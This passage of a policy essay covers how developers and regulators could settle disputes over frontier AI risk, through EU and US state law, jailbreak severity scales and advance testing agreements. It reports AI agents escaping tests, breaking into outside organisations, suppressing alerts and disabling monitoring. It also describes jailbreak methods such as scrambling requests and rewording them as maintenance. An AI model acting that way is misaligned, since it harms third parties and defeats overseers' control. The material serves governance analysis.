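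EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They can also review other decisions, but a challenge does not automatically suspend an order, so a developer might have to keep its model off the market until the court rules. EU judges tend to leave complex technical assessments to the Commission unless they find a clear error. The Commission's first finding is therefore likely to matter more than the appeal.

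Under the EU AI Act, the Commission has to prove a violation, but the developer has to produce the risk assessment that the Commission examines. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, and a company that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the Code lets developers decide what counts as an adequate justification. For example, OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, assuming that the model could have done the task. That choice was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it. But another company could count refusals as failures, get a lower score from an identical model, and present the difference as a technical result. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a standard list of such choices and make every developer explain its own. Officials would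 then know where two results stopped being comparable, though not which choice was right.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office and the public, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), so the Commission did not need an alert from its scientific panel to learn about it. Herbosch considers the breach reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and got into the systems of three outside organisations.

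Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations, which would make it easier to argue that the risk was European.

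Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, to open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies. Nearly 20 weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, the Commission had not publicly reached a finding about either company, though it had held its enforcement powers for most of that time.

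This pace is understandable for a first case where nobody has to decide overnight whether to take a product offline, but it would be much too slow for a dispute about a new release. Articles 90 to 93 let the Commission set deadlines for developers but don't give the Commission a deadline for finishing an evaluation.

### Does the Act cover a test that escapes?

The Commission may have to establish that the Act applies before anyone in Brussels can rule on the facts. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and lawyers cited by Constantin think the exemption puts such testing outside the Act's scope.

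People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives this view some support. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks that come from developing them, as well as from selling and using them. If that duty began only at release, the word "development" would add little. The research exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this is of limited help to the Commission because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these agents to attack strangers.

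The answer may differ between the two companies. California's attorney general describes the OpenAI agents as running on experimental versions of the company's models. If OpenAI had never put those versions on the market, the exemption fits fairly well. If Anthropic was testing a model it already offered in Europe, the testing did not come "before" the release, and the exemption would be much harder to invoke.

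The exemption's purpose supports the Commission's reading. Lawmakers can exempt laboratory work because it normally affects nobody outside the laboratory, and that reason no longer applies once an agent breaks into another company. But a court deciding on a fine of up to 3% of turnover may want clearer wording. If the companies win, the AI Office will have the least authority over the stage at which developers often remove a model's safeguards to study it, and the dispute will end without a ruling on whether either company was careless.

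### California and the missing risk tiers

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state does not choose the tests or decide how much danger is acceptable.

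The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking the law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains that OpenAI had published its framework in May, covering four categories of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The framework sorts models into risk tiers from one to three. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

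OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had put Astra in its highest category for cyber risk. But that policy has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face breach had drawn attention to.

The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* supports some parts of the accusation more than others. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It gives no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". A court might well find that the company never promised to publish a number for every category. But OpenAI also writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it publishes "details of these assessments" when it launches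 a model. SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. If OpenAI made such an estimate for Astra, it should have published at least some details of it. If it didn't, it seems to have departed from its framework by not making one.

The framework's examples of tier 2 models include one that can find and exploit gaps in monitoring systems. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had managed to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Whether that puts a given model in tier 2 depends on how reliably it does this, which testers could measure, but nothing in SB 53 would require them to. A judge would have to decide whether OpenAI followed its procedure, and the company could follow it perfectly and still choose the wrong tier.

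Anyone can complain, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which the law firm O'Melveny puts at up to $1 million per violation. If a court found three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. The state would have to prove its case like any other civil plaintiff, and SB 53 provides no expert panel to advise the judge. But California judges can appoint neutral experts under general rules of evidence, so a panel like the ones in the breast implant cases is possible.

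By early December no official appeared to have ruled publicly on the complaint. The Midas Project had a similar result in February, when it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own policy required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model both posed a high cyber risk and could work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that second ability. The company also called its own wording "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

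Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says of the companies that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." This is a weakness, because a company that promises less has less to fear from a complaint. The arrangement has some merit, since a state with few AI specialists can enforce a clear promise much more easily than it can write a good safety test. But OpenAI's promise was not clear, and the state had no earlier chance to ask the company to define its terms.

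### California's lawsuit

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted on the Hugging Face breach mainly with older laws. SB 53 did not cover the breach, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake. One likely reason for the gap is that companies have to report a loss of control only if it causes injury or comparable harm. They then have 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to Fortune (2026). In August, OpenAI asked for rules that go beyond reporting.

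California Attorney General Bonta's office announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public with its assurances about strict control and constant oversight of its tests. If a court agrees, voluntary safety statements will carry more legal risk than many companies probably expected when they made them.

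The two sides disagree about the cause of the breach, as the UN panel and its critics did. Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI's spokesperson said the state was singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Both statements could be true, since a danger that every lab knows about is, if anything, easier to foresee.

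They also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had told the public about only 27 incidents. OpenAI may have hidden serious incidents, or it may have published the serious ones and left out trivial ones. This looks like a good subject for joint fact-finding, in which a few people from each side could go through the logs, agree on what counts as losing control and sort every case by severity. Instead, Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. In court the state can demand the internal records, but that often takes months or years.

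The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), though it could be far higher if the court counted every misled customer. The state's request for a court order matters more, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The judge would then be deciding what safe testing involves, the kind of technical question that SB 53 leaves to the company.

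California may be moving away from that approach. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), issued two days after the lawsuit, announces next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

### New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Regulators would learn of an incident much sooner than under California's usual 15-day deadline,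 and could ask for logs before the company had settled on an explanation.

An earlier version of the New York bill would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban. The ban would have forced officials and developers to argue about how dangerous a model is, without a procedure for settling the argument. Under the final law, they will argue mostly about whether a company did what it said it would.

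Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could have noticed the missing tiers in OpenAI's reports without waiting for a nonprofit to complain. Whether the audits will help with harder disputes depends on how much the auditors can test for themselves. An auditor who only reads documents can confirm that a company assigned Astra to tier 1, but not that the assignment was correct.

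The audits begin in 2028, and an annual audit will usually come after the developer has replaced the disputed model. It could still leave the two sides less to argue about in the next dispute if the auditor has already confirmed how the company logs incidents and scores its tests.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

The federal government has relied mostly on developers' agreement. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary testing of frontier models and for classified benchmarks. Secrecy stops developers from training their models on the questions, but also from checking an unfavorable result. Officials could reduce this problem by showing the questions to a few company employees with security clearances, or by having a second government team regrade a sample of the answers.

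Voluntary testing also doesn't settle what happens after a bad result. A developer can decline the test or dispute the score, and officials who are still worried then have to look for another power, such as the export controls they used on Fable 5.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 names no penalty for a company that breaks its word. A company might keep its word anyway, because it wants good relations with the government or fears being blamed after an accident. California's lawsuit suggests that a state could act indirectly by treating a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, though this would work only if the promise was specific.

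### Licensed private verifiers

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a government commission license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Developers that chose to take part would get protection from lawsuits over harm that their customers caused by misusing a model. If a private organisation overlooked a developer's negligence, the commission could revoke the organisation's licence, and all the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

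The case for government-approved private verifiers is mainly practical. Private organisations can pay more than governments do, hire specialists quickly and revise a test within weeks. CAISI, with its small budget, would struggle to do the same for every new model. Several verifiers could also try different methods, and the better methods might spread. In a dispute, a verifier would have an advantage over the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI invited into their offices, because the government would have approved the verifier and could remove it.

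Critics worry that developers would shop for the most lenient verifier. Even if every verifier were equally strict, a developer could get an unsafe model certified by applying to one after another until one passed it. If there were five verifiers, each with an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing the model, the developer would have a 67% chance of getting a certificate (1 − 0.8^5). Real verifiers would probably make some of the same mistakes, which would lower this figure, but the developer would also know which verifiers had been lenient with other developers.

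Ball answers that a lenient verifier endangers its own licence and its clients' legal protection, so a sensible developer would avoid it. That would be convincing if failures came to light quickly, but serious AI accidents are rare, and a careless verifier could certify ten unsafe models without one of them causing a disaster. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a large verifier's licence if several major companies would lose their protection on the same day.

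An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better remedy. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe a trial in which they randomly assigned auditors to a randomly selected group of plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants went on to pollute less. The trial cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of the fees and repeat measurements. It is also easier to remeasure a chimney's smoke than to repeat a judgement about an AI system's safety. Still, the trial is strong evidence that auditors behave differently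 when the company they audit does not choose them.

A legislature could keep Ball's licensing system and have the commission assign the verifier. It could also require a developer to disclose all its applications, so that people could see when a certificate had been obtained on the fifth attempt. Both changes would reduce the flexibility that makes the proposal attractive to companies, and since joining is voluntary, some might stay out.

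### Where the two sides act together

| System | What developer and government do together | What one side does alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | They may hold a structured dialogue and agree on binding commitments | The Commission chooses the evaluators and decides |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing before a lawsuit | The developer writes its framework, and the attorney general decides whether to sue |
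| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing that settles a disputed fact | The developer writes its framework, and the state decides whether to seek a penalty |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Nothing directly, but an outside auditor examines the developer | The developer writes its framework |
| Executive order of 2 June | They agree to a test | The government sets the classified benchmarks |
| White House accord | They agree on commitments | The accord names no penalty for either side to enforce |
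| Ball's private verifiers | The government licenses verifiers, and the developer picks one | The government can revoke a licence |

Of the binding procedures covered here, only the EU's formally provides for negotiation between developer and regulator, and the Commission can skip it. The Commission could use these talks to discuss facts as well as remedies without a new law. Its AI Office could invite the developer to comment on the experts the office planned to appoint, agree with the developer on which version to test, and write down what each result would mean. The office could still decide alone if the talks failed, which would give the developer a reason to take them seriously.

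In California, the lawsuit may offer more room for a joint procedure than SB 53 does. The C8 panel also came out of a lawsuit, and Bonta and OpenAI could likewise agree to have jointly chosen experts review the 80 or more incidents, with a judge to enforce the agreement. But by then both sides would have committed themselves publicly, and the experts' findings would come too late for decisions about the models OpenAI was testing in July.

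## Agreeing on tests, thresholds and interim rules in advance

By the time California sued OpenAI, the two sides had publicly committed to different accounts of the Hugging Face breach. Psychological studies of how such commitments affect how people read evidence give a good reason to agree on a test before anyone knows its result. The most famous experiment, however, shows less than people often claim.

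### How people read unwelcome evidence

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave two invented studies of the death penalty to 48 Stanford students, half of whom strongly supported it and half of whom strongly opposed it. One study found that the death penalty deters murder and the other found that it does not. Supporters rated the study that found a deterrent effect as better conducted than the other by 3.1 points on a scale from −8 to 8, while opponents rated it as worse by 1.8 points. After reading both studies, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further towards the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points further away, so the same mixed evidence seemed to have increased their disagreement.

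Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the exercise online with 118 people and found a very similar pattern, but they dispute the conclusion. The students had reported their own changes of mind, and such reports may be inaccurate. Several later studies compared participants' views before and after instead, and none found the groups moving apart. The original experiment also had no control group, because everyone read the same mixture. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence.

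Other researchers fall between these positions. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence occasionally makes people more extreme. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found the effect mainly among people who started with the strongest views. People who argue a case for an AI company or an agency probably resemble that group more than they resemble the average student.

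The bias in how people judge a study's quality is better established. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, try harder to refute them and then judge them weaker. This can be reasonable, since someone with good reason to think a model is safe should be suspicious of a surprising result. But an engineer who spends a week looking for faults in an unwelcome test and an hour on a welcome one will find more faults in the unwelcome one, even if the tests are equally good.

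Experiments on commitment are closer to the problem that developers and regulators face. In a 1976 study by Barry Staw, business students who chose which division of a company to fund, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who had inherited the bad choice from someone else gave it about $9 million. Philip Tetlock and colleagues found in 1989 that people who expected to justify their views thought more self-critically if they had not yet stated a position, but mostly defended themselves if they had. *When Beliefs Yield* argues that people resist changing their minds partly because they want to protect their identity.

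Agreeing on a test early can also help, because people seem to stick to whatever they have committed to. In a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, people compared the lengths of lines while others gave wrong answers. Those who had first written down their own answer gave in to the group much less often. It is therefore better for a developer and a regulator to commit to a fair test before they commit to an answer. The participants were students with little at stake, and organisations may behave differently, for instance because they can ask someone who had no part in the original decision to review the result.

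Medical trials provide some evidence from higher-stakes work. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart and lung trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Registration probably explains part of the drop, because researchers could no longer see the results and then pick the outcome that looked best. But ordinary care had also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to outperform it.

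### What an advance agreement buys

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its new model is dangerous, and a regulator puts the chance at 40%. Each would restrict the model if it thought the chance was above 20%. They have a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones.

Bayes' rule gives the change each should make after a result. It is simplest in odds, the chance that the model is dangerous divided by the chance that it is safe:

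new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if dangerous / chance of the result if safe)

A flag multiplies the odds by 8 (0.80 / 0.10), and a clean result multiplies them by about 0.22 (0.20 / 0.90). The developer starts with a 2% probability, or odds of 0.0204 (0.02 / 0.98). A flag raises the odds to 0.163, or a probability of 14% (0.163 / 1.163).

| Results so far | Developer's estimate | Regulator's estimate | Decision |
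| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 40% | They disagree |
| Clean | 0.5% | 13% | Both would release |
| One flag | 14% | 84% | They disagree |
| Two independent flags | 57% | 98% | Both would restrict |
| One flag and one clean | 3.5% | 54% | They disagree |

The developer and regulator can reach the same decision without agreeing about the model, as long as they agree about the test. After a clean first result, they still hold very different beliefs about the model but no longer disagree about what to do. Two flags also bring them to the same decision. Before testing starts, the developer can expect a 91% chance of one of these two outcomes, and the regulator can expect an 88% chance.

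A signed agreement is useful even if the developer and regulator would reach the same decision without one. Nobody can check what a company really believes, and a company that has just received two flags has a strong reason to say it remains unconvinced. The parties should therefore state the rule in terms of results: release after a clean first test and restriction after two flags. Such a rule sets a decision threshold, a level of measured risk or capability at which a stated action follows. The threshold works only if both sides can see it, unlike the White House's unpublished testing framework.

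The 20% threshold reflects a judgement that leaving a dangerous model in use is four times as bad as restricting a safe one, because at a 20% probability of danger the expected harm from each is equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). A regulator that feared mass deaths might set the threshold at 1%. If it started from a 40% probability that the model was dangerous, it would need three clean results in a row before agreeing to a release.

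### When the parties dispute the test

This calculation won't settle the dispute if each side uses its own error rates. Suppose the developer argues after a flag that the test wrongly flags 40% of safe models, perhaps because testers count harmless security work as an attack. A flag then only doubles the odds that the model is dangerous. Two flags would raise the developer's estimate to about 8%, and it would take four to raise it above 20%. The regulator can do the same after a clean result. If it argues that weak elicitation makes testers miss half of all dangerous models, its estimate falls only to 27%, and it still wants a restriction.

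Either objection could be correct, but each side has more reason not to exaggerate before the test than after it, because it doesn't yet know which kind of error it will want to complain about. If a developer insists that the false-alarm rate is 40%, a clean result becomes less reassuring, and the regulator would put the chance of a real problem at 18% instead of 13%. If a regulator insists on a high miss rate, any flag becomes less convincing to the developer.

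They can also measure the error rates by running the test on systems whose status nobody disputes. If testers wrongly flagged 5 of 50 harmless systems, the true false-alarm rate would probably be between 3% and 22%. Even at 22%, two independent flags would still raise the developer's estimate just above the 20% threshold, as long as the test catches 80% of dangerous models. But there may not be 50 suitable systems, and a second flag adds much less evidence if both teams use the same prompts and grading program. In the extreme case, the second team repeats the first team's mistake, and the developer's estimate should stay at 14%.

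Success rates for jailbreaks are especially easy to dispute. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a single rate combines how fully the model complied, how harmful its answer was, what resources the attack required and how testers set up the test. It suggests reporting these separately and plotting successes against the number of attempts. Whether or not they follow this suggestion, a developer and a regulator would have to agree on the number of attempts beforehand.

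Agreed error rates also go out of date. CNAS recounts that in January 2026 Anthropic reported no universal jailbreaks after 198,000 attempts against its defences. In February UK AISI developed a stronger attack method. The attacker scrambles harmful requests until some get through, then gradually removes the scrambling while improving the attack to keep the share that gets through high. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. An agreement should let either side ask for a new test when such a method appears.

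### The draft jailbreak severity scale

Developers already set thresholds for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that every member of this industry body has published a framework covering advanced cyber threats, but that thresholds for these threats can be hard to set. After the Fable 5 dispute, some developers began working on a measure that governments could use too. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in development with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

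The scale has four axes:

| Axis | What gives a high score | What gives a low score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even experts | Existing tools can do the same, or an expert has to sort good output from bad |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and tasks | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work, with little skill from the user | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts |
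| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The sum of the four scores places a jailbreak at one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 without further scoring. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's example of a CJS-4, a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack.

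Scorers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the technique has uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix will be available soon, or if attackers could combine the technique with another open jailbreak.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the gain would have been large. Every scanner now detects it, so the same behaviour provides no gain and rates CJS-0.

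This moving baseline makes sense for a decision about one model, because blocking that model achieves little if attackers can use another. But developers raise the baseline themselves whenever they release a more capable model, so a jailbreak of the next model scores lower even though attackers have better tools overall. A regulator might therefore want a fixed, dated list of comparison models and a separate measure of absolute danger.

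The scale would have clarified the Fable 5 dispute without settling it. Eight models could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, so on Anthropic's account the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. Officials who believed the technique unlocked Mythos-level abilities would have scored it high on the same axis. Both sides would have seen that the dispute depended entirely on capability gain, but they would still have needed a harder test.

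Adding the scores can also give the same total to jailbreaks that officials might want to treat very differently, such as one that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else and one that scores 1 on every axis. Adding is defensible if each point multiplies the risk by about the same amount, since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. But Anthropic offers no evidence that a point for discoverability raises the risk as much as a point for capability gain. Scorers should publish all four scores as well as the level.

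Who does the scoring matters at least as much. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) welcome the scale but object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and benefit from understating them. The floor rule does not prevent this, because a developer can score each axis low from the start. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so. In the longer term, they want an outside clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and tell every affected company. The conflict of interest they describe is real, though they have their own interest in better reporting channels because they find and report jailbreaks themselves.

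Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) raises the same problem of ownership and adds that the scale ignores where people use a model. A jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The warning comes from experience with CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws on which Anthropic modelled its draft. US agencies spent years setting repair deadlines by CVSS score, although the score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The article's author helped found a rival scale at the nonprofit OWASP and suggests that OWASP host this work.

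Governments could write the scale instead. CNAS proposed one for CAISI and the NSA to use, which measures how universal a jailbreak is, how dangerous the abilities are that it unlocks, how widely available it is, and whether it works only in single exchanges or also in long tasks. CNAS also links severity to a response, ranging from a patch to identity checks to a full cut-off, whereas Anthropic's draft attaches no action to any level. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and proposes that federal agencies set hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities. Government scoring removes the developer's conflict of interest but can create one for officials. In June 2026, they would have been grading the jailbreak they were using to justify their own order. Scorers chosen by both sides would avoid both conflicts, whichever scale they used.

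Developers have so far continued to lead this work. Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These match three of Anthropic's four axes, and Anthropic belongs to the Forum, so the proposal may be a revision of the July draft. No regulator appears to have adopted either one by early December.

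### Interim rules and the burden of proof

Someone has to decide what happens to the model during testing. The main options differ in who is harmed if the decision is wrong and who benefits if the tests take longer.

| Interim rule | Cost if the model is dangerous | Cost if the model is safe | Who can afford delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full suspension | Very little | The developer loses sales, and all users lose the model | The regulator |
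| Limited access | Some risk of misuse or leaks by vetted users | Everyone outside the vetted group loses the model | Neither side entirely |
| Release with monitoring | Strangers suffer harm until monitors notice and act | Little beyond the monitoring | The developer |

Monitoring works best when harm is small at first and the developer can still withdraw the model. It is no use for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

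Limited access is often the easiest to agree on. Take the earlier example after one flag, when the developer's estimate is 14% and the regulator's is 84%. Let each day of open access to a dangerous model cost 4 units, and each day without a safe one cost 1. Suppose limited access prevents 90% of the harm and gives up 30% of the benefit. The expected daily costs are:

| Interim rule | Developer's estimate | Regulator's estimate |
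| --- | --- | --- |
| Open access | 0.56 | 3.37 |
| Limited access | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Full suspension | 0.86 | 0.16 |

The developer prefers limited access over either open access or suspension, although it would not restrict the model permanently. The regulator would rather suspend the model, but limited access is much closer to what it wants than open access is. These numbers are invented. If limited access lost more than about 59% of the benefit, the developer would prefer to keep the model open. The calculation also assumes that the developer gives harm to strangers as much weight as its own losses, which many companies would not do.

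Governments likewise do not bear most of the harm from their mistakes. The users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lost access, while the Commerce Department lost little by waiting. American courts partly address this problem. When a federal judge orders someone to stop doing something before hearing their side, the order normally expires within 14 days, and whoever requested it must put up money to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong. The federal government is exempt from putting up money, so a fixed end date is the more realistic protection for an AI order.

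The parties also need to decide who wins if the tests are inconclusive, for example if one result raises a concern and another is clean. This means deciding who has the burden of proof, as in the aspartame case. Whichever side doesn't have the burden has a reason to prolong the uncertainty.

A deadline can reduce that incentive. An American drug company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plans unless the FDA objects, so the agency cannot block a trial by doing nothing. US merger reviews also start with a 30-day wait, but if officials request more documents, they can normally extend the wait until 30 days after the companies supply them. An AI agreement could combine the two rules by ending the restriction after 30 days unless the testers have found a danger, but not counting days when the developer is withholding evidence it promised. For dangers that could kill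 many people, the restriction should stay until the developer has produced enough clean results, because lifting it wrongly would be much worse than a long delay.

### An invented dispute over 30 days

In a hypothetical case, a company called Larkfield sells a model with filters that block dangerous cyber requests, and a few vetted organisations use a version without them. A security firm reports that rewording requests as routine maintenance gets past the filters. Larkfield considers the finding trivial, but the regulator believes the rewording gives users the unfiltered version's abilities. Months earlier, the two had signed a standing agreement and approved a list of experts.

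The two sides choose 40 software flaws at random from a pool that the restricted version can exploit and other available models cannot. Testers get 20 attempts at each flaw. Both sides accept that success on 5% of such flaws would be tolerable and success on 20% would not, so they set the threshold at five of the 40. Testers would reach it about 5% of the time if the true share were 5%, and about 92% of the time if it were 20%. Because the sample is random, both sides can calculate these rates independently.

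| Day | What happens | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The firm reports to one office, which informs both sides | CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988 |
| 1 | Larkfield limits the model to vetted organisations for up to 30 days | The partial return of Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
| 2–3 | Both sides disclose their earlier tests, and Larkfield preserves a copy of the model and filters | The exchange of past test yields by the nuclear powers |
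| 3–5 | A referee helps them word the disputed claim | Mazur's letters to the power-line experts |
| 5 | Both sides choose three experts from the approved list | The choice of the C8 panel |
| 6 | Each side records its prediction and signs what it will do after each result | The Mellers protocol and DuPont's promise |
| 7–13 | A government team and a Larkfield team test the same 40 flaws and get 7 and 2 successes | The joint nuclear tests of 1988 |
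| 14–17 | Staff compare transcripts and find that Larkfield's software cut off long answers | Locke's work with Latham and Erez |
| 18–22 | Larkfield's team repeats its test with the fault repaired and gets 6 | The second experiments that the Mellers protocol allows |
| 24 | The experts find that the filters failed, and one attaches a reservation | The Maine subcommittee's letter of objection |
| 25 | Larkfield keeps access limited until a new filter holds the testers below five successes on 40 fresh flaws | DuPont's promise |
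| 30 | The experts publish their finding and state whether any redaction affects it | METR's risk report |

The repeated test is the step most open to abuse, because either side could use it to change a test after an unwelcome result, which the agreement should prevent. The experts therefore read about the fault and decide whether to allow a repeat before they see either team's score. They can allow only one repeat.

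The schedule is possible only because the slow steps, approving experts and negotiating terms, came first. Larkfield and the regulator would also have to build the pool of flaws beforehand and keep it secret, so that Larkfield could not train its filters on it. Nobody has run the whole sequence, and most of the precedents took much longer than 30 days.

The interim rule must also cover new events. If someone posted the technique online on day 4, its discoverability score would rise to the maximum. The agreement could require Larkfield, in that case, to suspend the model for everyone outside the vetted group's secure systems until Larkfield has a temporary filter. The regulator would keep its emergency powers, since an agency usually cannot give them up by agreement, but it could promise to give written reasons within a day if it departed from the agreement.

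When publishing their finding, the experts could follow *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which recommends limiting public reports to items such as overall results, system versions, scoring methods, uncertainty and sanitised examples. Readers would learn that the filters had failed on 7 and 6 of the 40 flaws, but not the wording that got past them.
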